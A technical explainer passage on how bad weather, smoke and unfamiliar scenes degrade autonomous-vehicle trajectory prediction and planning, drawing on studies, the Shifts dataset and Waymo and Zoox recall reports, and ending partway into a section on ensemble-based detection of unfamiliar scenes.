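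## What do rain, snow, smoke and darkness change?

A snowstorm can change every street in a city within hours, whereas roadworks change one street at a time, and the stored map stays as it was. Weather can make trajectory predictions less accurate because drivers and pedestrians move differently, sensors record their movements less well, and tyres grip less, which keeps cars from braking or turning as they did in the training data.

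### Slower cars, longer gaps and cautious pedestrians

Traffic engineers have measured how drivers react to weather. The speeds in the table come from *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?*, an overview by the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). The gaps between vehicles in snow come from *Parameter calibration method for car-following models under snowy weather conditions*. Free-flow speed is the speed drivers choose when nobody is in their way.

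| Measure | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flow speed | 2–13% lower in light rain, 6–17% in heavy rain | 5–64% lower |
| Speed on city main roads with traffic lights | 10–25% lower on wet roads | 30–40% lower on snow or slush |
| Time gap to the car ahead | Longer | 2.5–4.0 s instead of 1.5–2.0 s |

Lower speeds alone need not cause large prediction errors, because each car's track already includes its speed. Errors are more likely when the speed is about to change. Suppose a predictor trained in dry weather has learned that drivers follow about 1.75 seconds behind the car ahead. At 10 m/s, a driver in snow who keeps a gap of 3.25 seconds leaves 32.5 metres instead of 17.5. The predictor may forecast that this driver will speed up to close the gap.

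Rain also changes how much drivers differ from one another. FHWA reports that the variance of speeds can fall by 25%. *Calibration of parameters in microscopic traffic flow simulation models considering micro-meteorological information* gives a standard deviation of speed of 6.21 m/s for cars following each other in clear weather and 5.15 m/s in light rain, a 31% lower variance. By contrast, *Examining the effect of adverse weather on road transportation* found that gaps became longer and more varied, and more so in rain than in fog. Widening or narrowing every forecast by the same factor would therefore not correct for rain.

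Drivers' reactions to bad weather also differ between places. *Investigating Combined Impact of Adverse Road-Weather Conditions and Heavy Vehicles* cites a study in Salt Lake City, where bad weather increased the time lost moving off at a green light by 23%, and another in Waterloo, Ontario, where it hardly changed this delay.

There is less evidence about pedestrians. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) reports that they judge vehicle speed poorly in bad weather and so cross more conservatively. A predictor trained in dry weather would then expect too many people to step into a gap of a given length. People may also hurry to get out of the rain, in which case the predictor could underestimate their speed. Someone who crosses a 7-metre road at 1.8 m/s instead of 1.4 m/s reaches the other side about a second earlier.

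If snow hides the markings and drivers follow ruts half a lane to the side of the mapped lane, a forecast that follows the mapped lane is off by about 1.75 metres. Argoverse 2 still counts that as a hit, although the car is half in the neighbouring lane. Few recordings could show how often this happens. *SnowyLane* (2025), a study of lane detection, reports finding no suitable dataset of snow-covered roads, so it used a simulator.

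### A poorer record of the past

Rain, fog and snow scatter the signals that cameras, lidar and radar depend on. The perception software may then miss a road user for a few frames, place them slightly off their true position or detect one who isn't there.

A detector reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold recovers some missed objects but also produces more false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a camera-based detector could keep its misses within a 20% limit when it had a separate threshold for each kind of weather, whereas a single threshold for all weather failed in fog. The same method also brought misses back within the limit at night. But it produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, depending on the conditions, and a predictor that receives a false alarm may forecast a path for a nonexistent pedestrian.

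Small position errors matter because the predictor infers movement from them. Suppose each recorded position is independently off by about 10 centimetres, and the track has ten positions per second. A speed calculated from two neighbouring positions is then typically off by

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times0.1\ \text{m}}{0.1\ \text{s}}=1.4\ \text{m/s}$$

which is walking pace. Without smoothing, a person standing on the kerb can look as if they were setting off.

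*Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) measured how such noise affects two recent predictors, DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE. V2X (vehicle-to-everything) is radio communication through which vehicles share information such as their positions. Noise of 2 metres in those positions raised forecast errors to as much as four times their normal size. Retraining the predictors on noisy tracks kept errors below about 1.2 times normal. Smoothing the tracks with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with the position expected from earlier ones, worked less well, particularly for Forecast-MAE.

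Retraining is therefore promising, but the added noise did not come from weather. Snow can also hide a pedestrian completely, and a predictor that is robust to jitter may still fail when half the track is missing.

More recordings of bad weather don't always help either. *Beyond the Camera* (2026) forecasts sensor data instead of the paths of road users. Fog appeared in 23 of the 35 training sequences, yet in fog the lidar-only model's error two seconds ahead was 4.85 metres larger than that of a baseline that repeats the last lidar frame. Light snow was absent from training, but in light snow the version that combined lidar with ordinary and thermal cameras beat the baseline by 1.34 metres. In this small experiment, the choice of sensors may have mattered more than whether the weather was familiar.

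Radar helps with planning the ego vehicle's own path. *Radar2Plan* (2026) compared planned paths with recorded ones and found that in heavy snow, planners using only radar had errors 6.35 to 15.72 metres smaller than planners using only cameras. The radar planners also had smaller errors in every comparison in the dark. But they did better in clear weather on the same dataset too, so the result does not show how much of their advantage was due to darkness. Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so a vehicle that uses them should lose less of its tracks at night than one that relies on cameras.

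### Less grip

The friction coefficient $\mu$ between tyre and road limits braking and turning. *Parameter calibration method for car-following models under snowy weather conditions* gives values of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry roads and 0.1 to 0.3 for snow. The shortest stopping distance $d$ from speed $v$ is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

The highest speed on a bend follows from the friction limit that Bahari and colleagues applied to their altered roads.

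| | Dry road, $\mu=0.75$ | Snow, $\mu=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking | 7.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Stopping distance from 30 mph | 12 m | 46 m |
| Highest speed on a bend with a 30 m radius | 14.9 m/s | 7.7 m/s |

Low friction causes another conditional shift. On a dry road, a driver who starts braking gently 30 metres before a red light stops at the line. On snow with $\mu=0.2$, a driver who starts braking at the same point crosses the line at about 8 m/s (18 mph), even when braking as hard as the tyres allow. A predictor with no friction input receives the track of a car that is slowing down steadily. On a dry road, that driver could stop at the line by braking a little harder, so the predictor will probably forecast a stop.

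Drivers slow down to compensate, but usually not enough to stop in the same distance as on a dry road. The same study puts average speeds in snow 15 to 30% lower, which alone would shorten the stopping distance by 28 to 51%, but the loss of friction makes it at least 2.3 times as long. Even with the largest reduction in speed on the least slippery snow, the stopping distance is therefore about 14% longer than on a dry road, and the longer gaps between cars have to make up the difference. *A hybrid car-following behavior prediction framework for snowy weather* puts braking distances on snow at two to three times those on dry roads, which is at the low end of what these friction values imply.

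### Which route has the best evidence?

The most thorough measurements of how driving changes in these conditions come from traffic studies. Research on automated driving has concentrated on the sensors. *SceneFactory* (2026) notes that work on bad weather focuses primarily on perception and that comparatively few studies consider how vehicle dynamics change. It presents a simulator that calculates friction from the road's texture and the depth of water on it.

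Grip therefore has the weakest coverage, although its physics is the best understood. Most of the evidence on the other two routes doesn't measure forecast error. Traffic studies report average speeds and gaps without testing a predictor, and perception studies count missed objects. The noise experiment does measure forecast error, but it doesn't include weather.

*CARLA-Round* (2026) varies weather and traffic density at simulated roundabouts. Hard rain raised forecast error by 50%, and going from sparse to dense traffic doubled it. The dataset has only 449 paths across 25 scenarios, about 18 per scenario, so chance could affect these comparisons. Simulated drivers also react to rain only as programmed, so the 50% increase is a weak guide to real streets.

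Other recent work trains models on driving in snow. The car-following framework, for example, predicts how one driver follows another, which is a narrower task than forecasting several possible paths at a junction.

### The Shifts dataset

The largest test on real recordings combines weather with a change of city. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) presents 600,000 scenes from the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. They cover six locations, three seasons (all but spring), three times of day and four precipitation types: none, rain, sleet and snow. Each scene has five seconds of history and five seconds to forecast, with five positions per second.

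Malinin and colleagues divide the scenes by place and precipitation:

| Set | Places | Precipitation | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | None | 388,406 |
| Familiar development | Moscow | None | 27,036 |
| Familiar evaluation | Moscow | None | 26,865 |
| Shifted development | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | None, rain or snow | 9,569 |
| Shifted evaluation | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | None, rain, sleet or snow | 9,939 |

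Weather labels accompany the scenes, but Malinin and colleagues intend them for analysis, not as an input.

Their baselines use either behavioural cloning (BC), which imitates recorded paths with a simple recurrent network, or the deep imitative model (DIM), which uses a more flexible probability distribution. They tested each alone and as an ensemble of five, keeping the five best-rated paths. The table gives the results on the evaluation sets. Its last column is a negative log-likelihood that fixes the spread around every path at one metre, so it does not show whether the forecasts became wider.

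| Model | minADE, familiar | minADE, shifted | Rise in minADE | Rise in minFDE | Rise in negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, single | 0.829 m | 1.084 m | 31% | 40% | 64% |
| BC, five networks | 0.777 m | 1.014 m | 31% | 39% | 65% |
| DIM, single | 0.759 m | 0.942 m | 24% | 31% | 50% |
| DIM, five networks | 0.728 m | 0.918 m | 26% | 34% | 54% |

Malinin and colleagues also test whether a model's uncertainty identifies its worst forecasts. They plot a retention curve, which shows the average error that remains as forecasts are replaced with the true paths one by one, starting with the most uncertain. Suppose four forecasts have errors of 8, 2, 1 and 1 metres, an average of 3. If the most uncertain forecast is the one with the 8-metre error, replacing it reduces the average to 1 metre. If it is one with a 1-metre error, the average falls only to 2.75 metres. A smaller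 area under the curve is better, and replacing forecasts in random order gives an area of half the average error.

On the familiar and shifted evaluation scenes combined, with negative log-likelihood as the error, the area was 10.6 for the BC ensemble (32.6 for a random order) and 15.2 for the DIM ensemble (28.4 for a random order). BC's uncertainty was therefore more useful for finding bad forecasts, even though DIM had the lower average error. Neither ensemble's uncertainty separated shifted scenes from familiar ones, with AUROCs of about 52% for BC and 51% for DIM. Malinin and colleagues suggest that people's choices may create a lot of uncertainty in all the scenes.

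### City and weather change together

The 24 to 31% rise in minADE can't be attributed to bad weather alone, because most of the shifted scenes are dry. From the published counts, at most 2,057 of the 9,939 shifted evaluation scenes (21%) have rain, sleet or snow, and all of those are also in a new city.

If weather alone caused the rise for the DIM ensemble, its error in those scenes would have to be about 1.65 metres, more than twice the familiar 0.73. That seems high, but the averages don't rule it out. The shifted development set suggests that place matters. At most 18% of its scenes have precipitation, a similar limit, yet the DIM ensemble's minADE rose by only 9% there. Skolkovo is on the edge of Moscow, which may help explain the smaller rise.

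The recordings for a cleaner test already exist. About 69,000 Moscow scenes have rain, sleet or snow, and the standard data split excludes them all. Researchers could train a model on dry Moscow scenes and test it on these, with the same streets, sensors and map. The test would probably still understate the effect of poor sensor data, because Yandex removed scenes where it detected a system failure or where the perception software reported physically impossible movement.

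The standard split does not test darkness either, because about a third of all the scenes are at night and training includes night scenes from Moscow.

### More networks

Ensembles make forecasts more accurate, but they do little to close the gap between familiar and shifted conditions. Using five BC networks instead of one reduced minADE by about 6% on both the familiar and the shifted scenes in the Shifts dataset.

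In *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with two older predictors. An ensemble reduced GRIP++'s error by 6.4% when the training and test data came from the same dataset and by 6.3% when they came from different ones. It reduced Trajectron++'s error by 10.8% in both cases. The change of dataset therefore raised each predictor's error by almost the same percentage with the ensemble as without it.

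Shao and colleagues used datasets from different junctions, so their results concern changes of surroundings in general, not weather. They found that the motion of the vehicle being forecast had a relatively strong effect on both error and epistemic uncertainty. This suggests that weather may matter most when it changes how a vehicle moves.

### Restricting operation by weather

Operators can avoid some of these problems by excluding severe weather from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), field evaluations consistently find that the combined loss of information and grip is a main barrier to operating outside fair weather.

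Waymo tightened its limits on when and where its cars drive after floodwater swept one away in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 April 2026, the empty car slowed down on a 40 mph road and then drove into an impassable flooded section, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, it updated their maps and restricted operation during intense rain and in areas prone to flash floods, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it announced the recall.

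Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which the car detects a flooded lane that it may not be able to cross, then slows but does not stop. The fault was in the car's response to the water, and the filing does not attribute it to forecasts of other road users.

Caution also has drawbacks. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked traffic, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane got through easily. Keeping a fleet off the road in heavy snow can also harm the predictor in the long run, because the fleet collects no recordings of how people drive in those conditions.

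Restrictions work best for weather that an operator can foresee, but smoke from a fire comes without warning. On 20 June 2026, a car from Zoox, another robotaxi company, drove into heavy smoke from a fire in a traffic lane that nobody had closed off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed with remote guidance from a Zoox employee. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* reports that the company recalled 105 vehicles in July to improve how they detect and respond to smoke. Zoox doesn't attribute the defect to the forecasting of other road users either.

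Zoox says this was its only such incident. But in a letter to automated-vehicle companies earlier that month, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Even rare situations come up regularly in a large fleet. Waymo alone provides more than half a million trips a week, so its cars would encounter a situation that arises once in 100,000 trips about five times a week.

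## How does a wrong forecast turn into a bad driving decision?

Even a fleet that stays off the road in heavy snow meets unfamiliar scenes, and its planner has to act on whatever forecast it receives. The same forecast error of several metres can have no effect on the drive or lead to a crash, depending on how the planner uses the forecast, how fast the ego vehicle is moving and how soon the error becomes apparent.

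### Costs and limits

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes planning as an optimisation problem. The planner searches for the path with the lowest cost, where factors such as lost progress and jerky movement add to the cost. The path must also satisfy constraints, such as the vehicle's physics and traffic rules. Forecasts can enter the problem as a cost or as a constraint.

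As a cost, each forecast path counts in proportion to its probability. For a candidate path $\mathbf{e}$ of the ego vehicle, a simple version is

$$\text{cost}(\mathbf{e})=J(\mathbf{e})+\sum_{k}\pi_k\,C(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{s}^k)$$

where $J$ covers delay and discomfort, and $C$ is large if the candidate path conflicts with the other road user's forecast path $\mathbf{s}^k$, which has probability $\pi_k$.

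As a constraint, the forecast rules out every candidate path whose collision probability exceeds a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\hat{P}(\text{collision}\mid\mathbf{e})\le\epsilon$$

*Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (2020) limits the probability of collision at each time step, while *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) limits it over the whole planned path. The same limit is much stricter when it applies to the whole path. With 50 time steps and a limit of 1 in 100 at each, the probability of a collision somewhere along the path could in principle reach 50%. It would usually be far lower, because the risks at neighbouring time steps mostly concern the same possible collision.

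### How a risky path passes the limit

In the earlier example of the street with the bus stop, the predictor gives each pedestrian on the kerb a 1 in 1,000 chance of stepping out, but the true rate is 1 in 20. Suppose that the ego vehicle would hit anyone who stepped out if it kept its speed, and that the planner accepts a collision risk of up to 1 in 100. The forecast risk is a tenth of that limit, so the planner keeps the vehicle at its current speed, even though the true risk is five times the limit. Over 1,000 such encounters, the forecast implies one collision and the limit allows 10, but the expected number is 50.

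A planner that compares expected penalties can make the same mistake. If the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 20 for slowing down, a forecast collision probability of 0.1% gives keeping speed an expected penalty of 10 points, so the planner does not slow down. With the true probability of 5%, the expected penalty would be 500 points.

The weakness is that the probability $\hat{P}$ is an estimate from the predictor, as the hat indicates. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* acknowledges that any guarantee then relates to the estimated distribution. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour, 2025) addresses part of this problem by adding a margin for sampling error when the planner has to estimate the centres and spreads of the forecast from a limited number of samples. That margin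 would not help at the bus stop, because the samples there come from the wrong distribution and drawing more would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

Ren and colleagues also limit how badly a path may violate the constraint, using conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen share of the total probability. Unlike a plain probability limit, this distinguishes a slight overlap with another road user from a large one. The predictor's probabilities still determine which outcomes fall in that worst share and how much each one counts.

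### The car in the driveway

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was driving east in the right-hand lane of a street in Las Vegas. A passenger car was coming out of a driveway, apparently to turn left across the eastbound lanes. The robotaxi's software forecast that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind it. The car stopped instead. The robotaxi braked hard, but its front hit the front left of the car.

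NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) contains Zoox's account of the defect. When the robotaxi was travelling above 40 mph and a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would pull out. The planner could then choose a path based on that prediction and leave the robotaxi unable to respond in time.

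Zoox also says that the car stayed in the shoulder lane. If so, the robotaxi's original lane may have been clear, and it might have avoided the collision by driving straight on instead of steering around the forecast path. Slowing down in its lane would probably have been safer, because it would have left more room whether the car pulled out or stopped. But the planner was unlikely to choose that option if the predicted probability of the car stopping was very low.

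Zoox described the car as creeping forward in its recall report, but as "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane in a company statement reprinted in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025). A confident forecast would be easier to defend if the car was moving quickly. A car that leaves a driveway quickly is fairly likely to keep going, but a driver who creeps forward may only be trying to see past an obstacle.

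The recall report doesn't give the forecast's probabilities or say whether the training data lacked similar cars, so the crash is clear evidence of overconfidence but not of a distribution shift. As in Cruise's left-turn crash, the vehicle reacted to a manoeuvre the other driver did not complete.

Zoox paused all driverless operations after the crash. By 10 April, it had found in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and it resumed driving on slower routes. It confirmed the cause a day later and had updated the whole fleet by 17 April. The recall covered 270 vehicles. Zoox initially reported no injuries, but it added in the June version of its crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), that the other driver had claimed neck, back and wrist pain.

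Speed matters so much because braking distance, $v^2/2a$ at a constant deceleration $a$, grows with the square of the speed. The table illustrates this but does not reconstruct the crash. It assumes braking at 6 m/s² and a car that stops in the way 35 metres ahead.

| | 25 mph | 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 10 m | 27 m |
| Distance covered in each second before braking | 11 m | 18 m |
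| Longest delay that still allows a stop | 2.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Impact speed if braking starts one second late | No impact | 24 mph |

The same wrong forecast might cause a crash at 40 mph but not at 25 mph. The planner could follow it for two seconds at the lower speed and still stop in time, but for only half a second at the higher speed.

### Braking for nothing, and not moving at all

A false forecast of a collision can be dangerous too. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that hard braking by Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries.

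Zoox's chronology for NHTSA describes two such crashes, both involving test vehicles with a safety driver. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind.

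Zoox updated the software in 2024 but at first argued that neither problem was a safety defect, because such situations were unlikely and the crashes were not severe. It filed a recall in March 2025. The Las Vegas driveway crash happened less than four weeks later, after the robotaxi did the opposite and relied on another road user to keep moving.

A planner can also stop the vehicle from moving at all. Suppose that 20 people are standing near a crosswalk and the predictor gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of stepping into the ego vehicle's path. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

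$$1-0.999^{20}=2.0\%$$

This is twice the limit of 1 in 100, so the planner rejects every path that goes forward. Standing still is within the limit, so the vehicle waits until no more than 10 people are left, which could take a long time at a busy crosswalk.

Tightening the limit therefore does not fix the bus stop example. A limit of 1 in 2,000 would make the vehicle slow down there, but it would also make it slow down for a single pedestrian on any kerb where the forecast is 1 in 1,000.

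### Equal errors with different consequences

*Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) argues that forecasts with equal errors can lead to "vastly different outcomes". Suppose another car is slightly ahead of the ego vehicle in the lane to its left. In each row of the table, the car's forecast final position is off by 3 metres.

| What the car does | What the predictor forecasts | Likely effect on the ego vehicle |
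|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | Stays in its lane, 3 m further ahead | None |
| Stays in its lane | Moves 3 m sideways into the ego vehicle's lane | Brakes for nothing |
| Moves 3 m sideways into the ego vehicle's lane | Stays in its lane | Brakes late or collides |

The minFDE is the same in all three cases, so *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* proposes a metric that takes the planner into account. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a score meant to reflect how a predictor affects the driving. The score combines the forecast's error in metres with the diversity of its paths, and a network sets the balance between them by estimating how critical the scene is. Diversity matters because a planner can prepare for a lane change only if at least one forecast path contains it.

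Computing such a score requires an assumption about the planner. A cautious planner might leave enough room for the car in the last row of the table even if the forecast is wrong, while another might rely on the forecast completely.

### Does a more accurate predictor make a better driver?

A more direct approach is to connect the predictor to a planner and let the vehicle drive in a simulator. Researchers call this closed-loop testing because each forecast affects how the vehicle moves, which changes the scene for the next forecast. The usual benchmarks are open-loop, meaning they score each forecast against a recording.

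Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested eight predictors with two planners in a simulator where other road users react to the ego vehicle. They combined safety, speed and comfort into one driving score. That score correlated strongly with prediction error measured during the simulated drives, but had no significant correlation with average error on recorded scenes.

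Tran and colleagues attribute the mismatch between forecast error on recorded data and driving performance mainly to a "dynamics gap". If a forecast makes the ego vehicle brake, the car behind brakes too, but a recording in which the ego vehicle reacted differently cannot include that response. They calculate that this gap accounts for 77% of the mismatch with one planner and 70% with the other. These shares overlap with those of other causes, which can also be large. With the simpler planner, scoring several forecast paths instead of one would account for 70% by the same measure.

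Slow computation can also cancel out the benefit of an accurate forecast. In real-time simulation, a rule that assumes each road user keeps its current velocity had a driving score of 0.753, while HiVT, the transformer predictor, scored 0.616 and took 24 times as long to make each forecast. With 30 times as much computing time, HiVT's score rose to 0.753, while the rule's barely changed.

Bouzidi and colleagues trained predictors on four datasets and tested them in 50 interactive scenes from a fifth, nuPlan. The other road users followed their recorded paths, so they did not react to the ego vehicle. Of the two planners tested, one uses only the most likely path of each road user, and the other, a contingency planner, prepares for several forecast paths. The table gives the share of scenes in which the ego vehicle was at fault for a collision. The "mini" predictors are smaller versions, and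 the last row uses the true future paths instead of a predictor.

| Predictor | minADE while driving | Collisions, most likely path only | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 10% | 4% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% |
| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 14% | 8% |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.18 m | 14% | 4% |
| Rules based on current motion | 2.93 m (one path), 1.52 m (six paths) | 18% | 4% |
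| True future | 0 m | 12% | 2% |

The choice of planner made more difference than the choice of predictor. With 50 scenes, each collision counts for 2%, so the gap between MTR and MTR-Mini under the contingency planner is only three collisions. The results are no evidence that improving accuracy by a few centimetres prevents crashes, but they do not show that smaller predictors are safer.

In the last row, with the true paths, each road user has only one future, yet collisions still fell from 12% to 2%. Preparing for several futures can't explain that drop, so something else about the contingency planner must. One difference is that the simpler planner can accept less distance from other road users in exchange for more progress. The contingency planner also drove about 12% more slowly with the other predictors, so some of its safety may come from lower speed.

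Bouzidi and colleagues found that the full-sized learned predictors' errors were 47 to 55% higher in these interactive drives, where prediction matters most, than on nuPlan's validation scenes in general.

### Replanning and contingency plans

The most common safeguard is to plan again many times a second. A wrong forecast then does no harm if the predictor corrects it while the vehicle still has room to react. In the braking example, the predictor has about two seconds to make the correction at 25 mph and half a second at 40 mph.

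Replanning also needs forecasts that stay consistent from one update to the next. If a predictor gives going straight a 51% probability and turning 49%, a small change in the input can reverse the order, and a planner that uses only the most likely path may alternate between braking and accelerating. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that this is why AutoBot had low overall driving scores with the simpler planner. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between consistent forecasts and good driving. The two studies used different planners and predictors, which may explain the disagreement.

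A contingency planner postpones the choice. It prepares a separate plan $\mathbf{e}^k$ for each future, or group of futures, but all the plans must begin in the same way:

$$\mathbf{e}^1_t=\mathbf{e}^2_t=\dots=\mathbf{e}^K_t\quad\text{for } t\le t_b$$

Until the branching time $t_b$, the vehicle takes only actions that fit every plan. One plan would allow for the car in the driveway pulling out and another for it stopping, and both could start with braking within the lane. By the time the plans diverge, the other car's movement may have shown which one is right.

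This protects the vehicle only against futures that the forecast contains. If the predictor never produces the path in which the car stops, the vehicle will have no plan for it.

### Independent checks and worst cases

Another safeguard is to check the chosen path separately. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), its cars have a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the paths a generative model produces. Waymo does not specify there what the layer checks the paths against. If it relies on the same forecasts as the planner, it will repeat the planner's mistake. A check that uses the latest sensor measurements and the limits of physics can catch a wrong forecast, though perhaps only when a collision is already close.

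An independent check can also act on a wrong forecast, as Cruise's reflexive planner did in the left-turn crash.

The strictest check uses no probabilities and covers every place a road user could physically reach. For a pedestrian who can run at 3.5 m/s, that area is a circle whose radius grows by 3.5 metres every second. If the planner keeps the car out of all such areas, a wrong mode probability cannot cause a collision.

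The price is very slow driving. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from the ego vehicle's path and could be in it 0.57 seconds later. At every moment of its approach, the vehicle must be able either to stop before reaching the pedestrian or to get past within 0.57 seconds. With braking at 6 m/s², one of these is always possible only if

$$\frac{v^2}{2\times6}\le0.57\,v$$

which gives a top speed of about 6.9 m/s, or 15 mph. For a pedestrian 1 metre away, it is about 8 mph. This ignores reaction time and the length of the vehicle, both of which would lower the speed further. A vehicle that followed this rule on an ordinary shopping street would hold up traffic all day.

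Designers can shrink the reachable areas by assuming, for instance, that pedestrians stay on the pavement and drivers stop at red lights. The check then fails when somebody breaks one of these assumptions. A practical system might use the worst case only for the next fraction of a second and rely on forecasts after that. This limits the severity of a crash but does not rule one out. The tracks also need to be accurate, because a worst-case area around the wrong position gives no protection.

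### Planning without a separate predictor

Some recent systems plan the ego vehicle's path directly from sensor data or a description of the scene. Most of them learn to imitate what drivers in the training data did in similar scenes. They make no separate forecast, but their training data still reflects how other people behaved. If drivers rarely slowed for pedestrians on the kerb because those pedestrians rarely stepped out, an imitation planner will learn not to slow either, and it will drive the same way past the bus stop.

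*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners trained on US and Singaporean data in 1,182 scenes from four German cities and San Francisco. The scenes come from drone recordings and contain many more pedestrians and cyclists than the usual nuPlan tests. Imitation planners' scores fell by up to 76%. A rule-based planner also scored much lower, mainly because it made less progress, but it had the fewest collisions.

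The benchmark includes pedestrian areas and parking lots, so some of the fall may reflect harder scenes. But the falls were large even though Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several scoring thresholds. For example, a vehicle could leave the drivable area by 3 metres instead of 0.3 before this counted as a violation.

CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, lost less performance. It learns by trial and error in a simulator, so its training includes the situations that its own mistakes lead to. In a separate test, Canevaro and colleagues added random errors to the vehicle's acceleration and steering, and CaRL's score fell by at most 8%. An imitation planner gets less practice at recovering because its training data mostly shows drivers who were already in a sensible position. However, CaRL is only one planner, and reinforcement learning can also build wrong assumptions into a plan,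 because the simulator has to assume how other people behave.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolated the effect of unfamiliar scenes more carefully, using 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned driving models, the share of routes completed successfully was on average 22.8% lower for the unfamiliar versions.

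The four strongest models did worst in what the benchmark calls behavioural scenarios, where a combined score of driving quality and success fell by 53.6%. "Behavioural" here refers to the ego vehicle, which has to do something it rarely did in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or staying behind pedestrians walking in the road. In one blocked-road scene, TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, correctly detected a vehicle in its way but planned to drive at full speed and hit it. Better perception would not have been enough, because PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of all objects from the simulator and still had the largest fall on the blocked roads, at 69.5%.

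A rule-based planner lost only 1.7% over the whole benchmark, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios. Its result shows that the routes can be driven, but it doesn't show that rule-based planners cope better with surprises.

Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a planner on simulated city streets in Parma, Italy, and tested it on motorways and in unseen parts of the city. The planner collided in 2.75% of the unfamiliar drives and 3.75% of the familiar ones. With 100 unfamiliar drives, 2.75% is about three collisions, too few to show that it drove more safely there. Ceresini and colleagues also point out that motorways involve fewer difficult decisions.

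Most of the collisions in that experiment involved other vehicles driving aggressively, for example by cutting in with too little space. The planner receives a single snapshot of the scene, including everyone's speed but not their earlier movement, so it cannot anticipate such a manoeuvre far in advance. Ceresini and colleagues suggest adding a history of the scene or an explicit model of what other drivers intend, which would reintroduce much of what a predictor does.

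Removing the predictor also makes mistakes harder to trace. After the driveway crash, Zoox could identify the wrong forecast and test a correction in simulation. If a direct planner had steered towards the same car, engineers could not tell from its path alone whether it had predicted that the car would pull out, failed to detect it or learned a poor response to cars in driveways.

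## Can a car notice that it has left its training data?

A planner could slow down or leave more room if the vehicle detected in time that a scene was unlike its training data. A detector gives each scene or road user a score, which should be higher for unfamiliar ones. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually report the detector's AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar scene scores higher than a random familiar one. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

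### Disagreement between networks

The networks in an ensemble tend to disagree more in unfamiliar scenes. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, apply this to the ego vehicle's own plans. Each network $k$ in their ensemble estimates how likely an expert driver would be to take path $\mathbf{y}$ in scene $\mathbf{x}$, and the score is the variance of these estimates:

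$$u(\mathbf{y})=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\big]$$

Three networks that return −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1 have a variance of 0.007. If they return −2, −4 and −9, it is 8.7.

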